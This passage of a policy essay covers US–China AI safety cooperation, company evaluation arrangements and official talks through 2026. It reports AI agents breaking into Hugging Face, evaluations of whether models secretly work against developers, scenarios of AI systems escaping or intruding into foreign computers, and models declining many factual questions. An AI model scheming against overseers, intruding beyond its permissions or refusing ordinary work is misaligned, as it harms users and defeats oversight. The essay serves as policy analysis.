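A public collection of tests for false statements or bias would be quite similar to this precedent. Every developer needs such tests, none makes much money from them, and companies in both countries could pay universities to write them. Other safety research fits less well, because much of it could also improve a product or help an attacker.

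The Bermuda rules depended on funders who paid for most of the work, whereas foundations pay for only a small part of AI research. Foundations could require their own grantees to publish evaluations within, say, 60 days of warning the developer, but could not impose this on OpenAI or Alibaba.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The American AI companies Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded a consortium, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023 and promised to share good practice with one another, legislators and researchers, according to The Star's *Tech giants form AI group focused on ensuring safety* (2023). Amazon and Meta joined in 2024.

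In March 2025, all the member companies of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about dangers specific to frontier AI. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a year of work with the companies' experts and lawyers to decide what they could share. They settled on model weaknesses, threats such as particular attackers, and "capabilities of concern", which the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists as including abilities that could help someone make a biological weapon. The agreement is voluntary, so a company can still keep quiet about a flaw that would embarrass it.

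None of the companies that founded or joined the Forum in those years was Chinese, and a Chinese company would now find it very awkward to join. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced that they would use the Forum to share information about Chinese-linked industrial espionage. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from FDD, a hawkish Washington think tank, welcomes the plan as a strong first step. A common threat also brought the drug companies together, but here the threat includes some of the companies that a forum spanning both countries would need as members.

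### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results in August. They tested models already on sale and relaxed some of the outer safeguards to see how the models themselves behaved.

Anthropic's testers found that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped more readily than Claude with simulated misuse, such as making drugs or weapons. OpenAI's testers found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more questions but also got more wrong. Each company could see a weakness that its own tests might have led it to accept.

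The exercise needed no treaty or regulator, but the companies remained in commercial conflict. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, claiming that OpenAI's engineers had broken its terms before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that comparing competitors' models was standard practice. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests.

No Chinese company took part, though the design would suit one quite well because each side can run its tests in its own country. DeepSeek and an American developer could test each other's open-weight models. The exchange would be less equal with Anthropic or OpenAI, which do not offer their closed models in China.

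### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Such evaluators could observe a model during training and talk to the people building it.

Anthropic chose Accenture first and is paying for its work directly, although it says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since an agreement in December 2025. On the day Anthropic announced the arrangement, more than 100 researchers, including Hinton, published a letter saying evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies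 they assess. Accenture does not seem to meet that condition.

Anthropic was also discussing a role for METR, which would fund its own work. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, questions its independence because METR has ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

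OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table summarises the terms, most of which the American AI commentator Zvi quotes or describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information from the reports |
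| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One run only; narrower than METR proposed |
| Transluce | Check the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks at first; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Study models' internal workings during training | Main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

These terms fall well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at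 all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the research teams' members. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the criticism.

If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system failed for a week, Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Readers would then learn that something was missing, though perhaps not what. OpenAI may not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

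All the companies in these arrangements are American or work for American developers. The same is true of the signatories to the voluntary accord that President Trump presented in September 2026, in which developers agreed to work with outside auditors. They were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). A Chinese evaluator working inside an American developer would probably need an export licence.

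### Promises by Chinese companies

Chinese companies have made separate promises. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent when organisers renewed the commitments that 17 Chinese developers had signed in 2024. It also reports that no Chinese signatory of the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and that companies from other countries had a patchy record too. According to AI Safety in China, 13 Chinese companies signed commitments in February 2026 on the safety of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

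In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, together with tests of Chinese and foreign models. The laboratory's scientists used Britain's Inspect software and studied many of the same dangers as British and American testers, by similar methods, without any agreement between companies. The laboratory has state backing, so it is an example of independence from companies more than from government.

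Z.ai and MiniMax had to describe their businesses to investors before selling shares on the stock market, and AI Safety in China calls their filings a new source of information on how Chinese developers present safety. Companies have reason to make their safety work sound reassuring in these filings, but they may face penalties for misleading investors.

### Non-profit laboratories and public computers

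A non-profit laboratory can study safety without having to sell a model. Bengio founded LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors, including Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype. Its researchers are trying to build "Scientist AI", which would estimate how likely statements are to be true and have no goals of its own.

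LawZero proposes to use such a system as a guard. Before an AI agent carries out an action, the guard would estimate the probability that the action causes serious harm and block it if that probability exceeds a set limit. The guard is useful only if its estimates are accurate in unfamiliar situations, which is hard to test.

Canada is a promising home for such a laboratory, since its AI researchers have been moving closer to both American and Chinese colleagues. But $30 million is about a sixth of the training run's cost, calculated above, so LawZero would need a developer's model or much more money to show that its method works at the frontier.

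OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 but created a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money for computers. The non-profit side still has some power. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, testified that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models and met no resistance, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). The group doubts, however, that the non-profit supervises the company as closely as it should.

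Publicly funded computing is another way to reduce dependence on companies. The US government began a pilot scheme in 2024 to give academics access to computing power, but it relied partly on gifts from industry, including $30 million in support from Nvidia and $20 million in credits from Microsoft. A larger public scheme could free researchers from companies' terms, but the government running it would decide whether a project with Chinese partners could use the machines.

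### When a few donors pay

Donors can steer a field without giving orders. If the two or three largest foundations care most about AI that escapes human control, young researchers will study that, and those who consider bias or surveillance more urgent will struggle to find funding. A Chinese scientist who wants a place at a dialogue may likewise learn which subjects interest its sponsors.

Some donors also have ties to the companies. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and gained a seat on its board. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. More such donors may follow. *AI's Economic Reckoning* (Guggenheim, 2026) reports that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, many of whom will soon be very rich, are looking for causes to support. If they fund evaluations with money from company shares, a damaging result could reduce their own wealth.

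Donors reply that few others were willing to pay. In 2025 Open Philanthropy published an appeal for more funders to enter the field, which a foundation that wanted to control the field would not do. Philanthropy also lets METR refuse money from AI companies. This is a good answer to the charge that donors crowd out other funders, but a weaker answer to the charge that they choose the research questions. A fund pooled from many donors, with an independent panel awarding the grants, would better address the second charge, especially if the panel included Chinese scientists.

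### The employees' letter

Employees of competing companies can sometimes agree on things their employers have not. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, 1,134 of them published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta among their employers, along with smaller companies such as Thinking Machines and London-based Inherent Laboratories. Willison (2026) notes that the letter had 1,324 signatures by early August. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI to found a rival company; and Amodei.

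The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to the letter as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They did not ask their employers to slow down. Earlier that year, nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI had signed a letter urging their own companies to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. A company can refuse a contract on its own, but it may fall behind if it slows down and its competitors don't.

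Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position with a standard problem from game theory. Suppose two developers must each decide whether to spend three more months testing a model. If both test, each earns $5 billion. If both rush, accidents and lost trust reduce this to $4 billion each. If only one rushes, it earns $7 billion and the other earns $2 billion. Each company earns $2 billion more by rushing, whatever the other does, so both rush and earn less than if both had tested.

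A $3 billion fine for rushing would make testing more profitable. A company that rushed alone would keep $4 billion, less than the $5 billion it could earn by testing. If its competitor also rushed, it would keep $1 billion, less than the $2 billion it could earn by testing. Private companies cannot easily impose such a fine on each other, and competition law might treat an agreement to do so as a cartel. Companies that compete for years may learn to avoid rushing without a fine, but only if each can see whether the other is keeping its word.

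If the second developer is Chinese, an American fine does not apply to it. The American company would test and earn $2 billion while its competitor rushed and earned $7 billion. This is a strong reason to make the effort international, but the letter's known signatories worked mostly for American companies and appealed only to the US government.

Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reports that OpenAI endorsed the idea and said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. A leading company has a commercial reason to favor a general slowdown, since competitors would find it harder to overtake. That does not show the employees were insincere, and some of the tools they want, such as counters of how much computing a developer has used, would let outsiders check the leading companies as well.

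## How unofficial findings reach governments

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" appealed to the US government because private groups can measure a danger or propose a rule but cannot make anyone follow it. Scientists in the unofficial dialogues have the same limitation, and they need to persuade two governments. Political scientists have a theory of how experts do this, which can be checked against the official talks on AI since 2024.

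### Epistemic communities

An epistemic community is a network of experts who share beliefs about a problem's causes and whose advice shapes policy. In his introduction to a special issue of *International Organization*, Peter Haas (1992) explained how such a network can change what states do. Leaders facing a problem they do not understand, often after a shock, turn to specialists. The specialists explain what causes the problem, which makes some choices look sensible and others pointless. If specialists then take posts in ministries, regulators or international bodies, their view of the problem can outlast the crisis.

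Suppose an American AI system breaks into a Chinese bank during a test. If advisers in Beijing believe such systems can act without orders, they will tell Xi it was an accident, and he may want a way for each country to report accidents. If they believe only a government could have planned the break-in, he may consider retaliation. He wants to keep the banks safe in both cases, but his advisers' beliefs change how he thinks he can do that.

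By Haas's definition, members of an epistemic community share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence and a practical aim. Lobbyists may also share an aim, but Haas expects an epistemic community to withdraw from the debate if evidence undermines its beliefs about causes. His example is atmospheric scientists who kept to their scientific beliefs even when these conflicted with their company's immediate economic needs.

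In the same issue, Emanuel Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) applied the concept to nuclear weapons. He argued that an American epistemic community played a key role in spreading the idea of arms control internationally, although that community consisted of several factions with common rivals.

People in the AI dialogues only partly fit the definition of an epistemic community. They have a common aim, but a participant writing in Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* was struck by how differently the two sides understand "AI safety". They agree more about misuse by terrorists and hackers than about AI escaping human control, so they are closer to an epistemic community on misuse.

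### What would count against the theory

According to Haas, researchers who want to show that experts influenced a policy must establish who the experts were and what they believed, trace whom they advised and when, and identify plausible policies that leaders rejected because of the advice. They must also consider other explanations and compare governments that had such advisers with those that did not.

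The theory would therefore be less plausible if leaders had settled a policy before the experts spoke, if governments without those experts chose the same policy, or if the experts held the right posts but the government ignored them.

Haas makes such failures harder to recognise by accepting that leaders sometimes consult experts to justify a decision they have already made, to postpone one, or to have somebody to blame, but that these experts may still get their way. A determined supporter of the theory could therefore count almost any consultation as a success. Mai'a Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complains that most later research has looked narrowly at scientists and at single cases. A single case cannot provide the comparison Haas wanted.

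Haas also cites studies of American policy that found scientists' influence was slight and temporary at best, and other research that found informal links between officials of different countries weakened as an issue became politically important. AI is now politically important enough that three meetings between the American and Chinese presidents in 2026 dealt with it.

### The official talks, 2024 to 2026

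American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi said that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. After Trump returned to office in January 2025, official dialogue on AI safety largely stalled, and the two governments argued mainly about chips.

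In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi discussed a new official dialogue but did not formalise it, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Treasury Secretary Bessent wanted to stop powerful models from reaching non-state actors. Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, seemed open to a wider agenda and spoke of a "race to the top" on safety, according to AI Safety in China.

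On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that each country alert the other to AI incidents that could threaten national security. The Americans kept chip controls out of the discussion, Stanciuc (2026) notes in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Days later the two presidents agreed in Washington to set up a channel for such alerts, according to the White House account in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026). They also agreed to an ongoing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November.

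On 10 November Bessent described plans for the dialogue but did not say whether the alert channel was working, as VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) points out. A week later neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

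Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The most specific result is the understanding that humans must take part in military decisions, which the public knows of mainly from Bessent. In one interview, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. A drone that chose its own target in a small skirmish would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. China's state news agency quoted Xi only as saying that AI should remain "under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military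 Situations* (2026).

Back in Washington the next day, Trump said that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody has explained what these would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

### Did the dialogues have anything to do with it?

No known document traces any of these steps to an unofficial dialogue. Each step followed unofficial work on the same subject, but each also has another good explanation.

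| Official step | Earlier unofficial work | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Brookings–Tsinghua talks since 2019 | AI had reached the presidents' agenda in 2023 |
| Statement on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Brookings–Tsinghua support for the same principle | Neither government wanted a machine to start a nuclear war |
| Agreement to talk, May 2026 | Both main dialogue series had taken up misuse by non-state actors | New models had become much better at hacking |
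| Dialogue and alert channel, September 2026 | Scientists in Venice had proposed agreements for AI emergencies | OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July |
| Military understanding, November 2026 | Brookings–Tsinghua definitions of autonomous weapons | Biden and Xi had accepted a similar principle in 2024 |

Some government measures closely resemble earlier unofficial proposals. Before the May summit, Kyle Chan, a China expert at Brookings, recommended official communication channels on AI risks, non-binding safety guidelines and limited sharing of information about incidents, according to Tech Policy Press. By November the two governments had agreed to a channel for incidents, and Bessent expected them to exchange testing practices. Officials may have listened to Chan or people who thought like him, or they may have reached the same ideas themselves, since a hotline is an obvious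 response to a dangerous accident.

The timing of official talks is evidence against giving the dialogues much credit for them. The Brookings–Tsinghua talks have continued since 2019, so they cannot by themselves explain why official talks began in 2024, stalled in 2025 and resumed in 2026. Changes of president and the alarming abilities of new models explain the pattern better. The dialogues could still have influenced what officials discussed once their leaders wanted to talk, which is roughly what Haas would expect after a shock.

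### Thirteen experts on what is feasible

Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat and a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, ran a poll on which subjects official talks could usefully take up, for an article in ChinaTalk before the September 2026 summit. He polled seven former US officials who had taken part in talks with China under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden, and six people involved in Track 2 talks on AI safety. Each gave twelve topics two ratings from 1 to 5, one for the chance that governments could make meaningful progress and one for how much progress would reduce serious risks.

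Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance: nuclear risk, on which the governments had already reached some agreement under Biden, and using new AI models to find and fix weaknesses in open-source software. The Track 2 group was more hopeful about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, the leading subjects were the use of AI to make chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons; biosecurity controls on models; non-state actors; and renewed talks on nuclear risk. Three of these concern misuse that threatens both governments, much like the subjects the private dialogues have chosen since late 2025.

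The poll is far too small to measure expert opinion. If one of the seven former officials had changed a score from 2 to 4, the group's average would have risen by almost 0.3 on a five-point scale. Kimmel chose the former officials from his own professional contacts and found the others through contacts and referrals. All the negotiators were American, so the poll doesn't measure what their Chinese counterparts consider feasible. Each group also has an obvious reason for its view, since the negotiators remember failed talks and the Track 2 participants have chosen to spend their time on new talks.

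The negotiators have reason to be pessimistic, however. China suspended several dialogues after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan in 2022. During the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023, the American defence secretary tried to use a crisis hotline, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. An alert channel for AI could fail in the same way, even if scientists define an incident carefully.

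### Technical standards

In his essay for China Focus, Li suggests appointing people to carry the dialogues' definitions to two standards bodies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the United States and a committee called TC260 in China. A definition in a technical standard can end up in contracts and inspections without a treaty.

The dialogues' definitions are immediately useful for the alert channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. Their experts define "loss of control" differently, so the experts could propose a threshold that avoids the term. For example, each government might report any AI system that enters computers in the other country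 without permission, whatever the reason. Triolo considers such an intrusion a likely trigger.

In Washington, this route fails because nobody is responsible for passing the dialogues' work to NIST, and NIST has lost influence. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to the most capable models before release. The order puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency in charge and gives NIST only an advisory role (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). NIST's testing centre has its own agreements with five developers, but it is unclear whether its tests will be connected to the new scheme. Scientists who persuade NIST may therefore still not reach the agencies in charge.

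Research enters Chinese rules more easily. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which participants said that Chinese AI law uses the International AI Safety Report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk. If they are right, this is better evidence of expert influence than anything in the record of the summits, though the British government commissioned the report, so it was not wholly unofficial.

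Even after findings reach Beijing, ambiguous terms can cause problems. Xi has called for AI that is "secure and controllable". Kimmel warns that a phrase like this can refer to protecting users or to protecting China's technology from foreign threats. Two countries could therefore adopt the same sentence as a standard and use it for different purposes.

### Experts in office and briefings

Jade Leung is Li's best example of a researcher who took her ideas into government. She worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and at OpenAI before becoming chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute. Li gives no comparable American example, and he thinks the US government draws its AI officials mainly from specialists in security competition with China. In June 2026 President Trump proposed a reserve of private-sector specialists for national security work on AI. The reserve could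 bring in safety researchers, but those who have worked closely with Chinese colleagues will probably find it harder to join.

Some experts in Beijing are inside or close to the government, and they called for official talks before the governments agreed to hold them. In January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences asked for the official dialogue to be revived. In February, Fu Ying, a former vice minister who took part in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks. They may have persuaded their leaders, or they may have known what their leaders were considering and prepared foreign opinion for it. A foreign scientist cannot tell which, or whether giving these experts a finding will change anyone's mind.

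Experts outside government can still brief officials. Li wants Congress to treat the dialogues as "intelligence, not concession", because Americans learn from them how Chinese thinking about AI is changing. Senator Bernie Sanders has publicly invited Xue Lan and Zeng Yi to discuss AI safety. But Bessent, who manages economic relations, leads the American side of the official talks, while most of the scientists' contacts are probably in science agencies and AI institutes. Kimmel proposes that the government publish a call for comments, as it did for new trade arrangements after the May summit. The government could ask which safety measures would work less well without the other government's involvement.

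Chinese officials have received the IDAIS scientists in person, but they have not published what they did with the advice. Companies on either side have little part in the official talks. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, expects companies to keep pressing for an advantage whatever the governments agree. Their small role in the talks also weakens the alert channel, because an AI developer will often be the first to know that its system has escaped.

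### The UN panel and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Governments have also created international bodies that could use scientists' findings. The United Nations set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members from all regions. Bengio, who helped found IDAIS, chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel presented its first report in Geneva in July 2026 at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting open to all 193 member states.

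The AI panel warned that evidence of a danger may become clear only when it is too late to act, but it made no policy recommendations because its chairs feared that these would politicise the evidence. This may keep both powers reading the reports, but it leaves delegates without policy options to negotiate over. The RAINS model avoided this problem by showing diplomats the cost of each option and letting them choose. The AI panel could similarly estimate, for instance, how much delay and expense different kinds of testing would cause.

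The US government is unlikely to act on the panel's work for now. It sent a White House adviser to the Geneva meeting, but Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The meetings may not continue after May 2027, since the UN has so far approved only one more session, in New York that month.

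China supports UN oversight but is also building a body of its own. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026. No Western countries and few African ones signed. In the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, participants called the organization more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments.

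Officials in Washington would immediately be suspicious of a safety finding that came through the Chinese organisation. The organisation's members might also give it little attention, because Beijing presents the organisation mainly as help for countries that want to develop their own AI. In consultations before the UN meeting, governments were the only group that ranked such help first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

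### Delay, image and knowledge of the other side

Critics of official talks argue that a government can take part without intending to change anything. Kimmel, who favours talks, fairly describes the motives they suspect. A government may need an achievement to announce at a summit, want to look responsible, or hope to delay binding rules through long negotiations. Some critics think China gains most from delay because it often prefers the status quo. This view has some support, since the Chinese delegation came to Geneva to talk about export controls. Trump announced guardrails without giving any details, which suggests that the concern about image applies to Washington too.

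Unofficial talks can serve the same purposes, and their supporters accept that the talks can do harm. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) advises organisers on how to avoid harmful outcomes. Heide later helped found the forum that runs IDAIS. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) warns in *Topics for Track IIs* that participants might spread dangerous technical knowledge or reveal what their country's systems can do.

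Defenders reply that even talks without an agreement teach each side something about the other. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that relations now allow, but he still sees value in talks that help both governments understand the risks. In Geneva, for example, the Americans learned that Beijing connected AI safety with chips. They may have learned from that failure when they kept chips out of the 2026 alert proposal, though nobody involved has said so.

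Talks delay a government's actions only if it holds back while they continue, and Washington did not. In November 2026, three days before the summit in Shenzhen, it tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips. The Treasury, whose secretary leads the American side of the AI dialogue, helped write the new rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.
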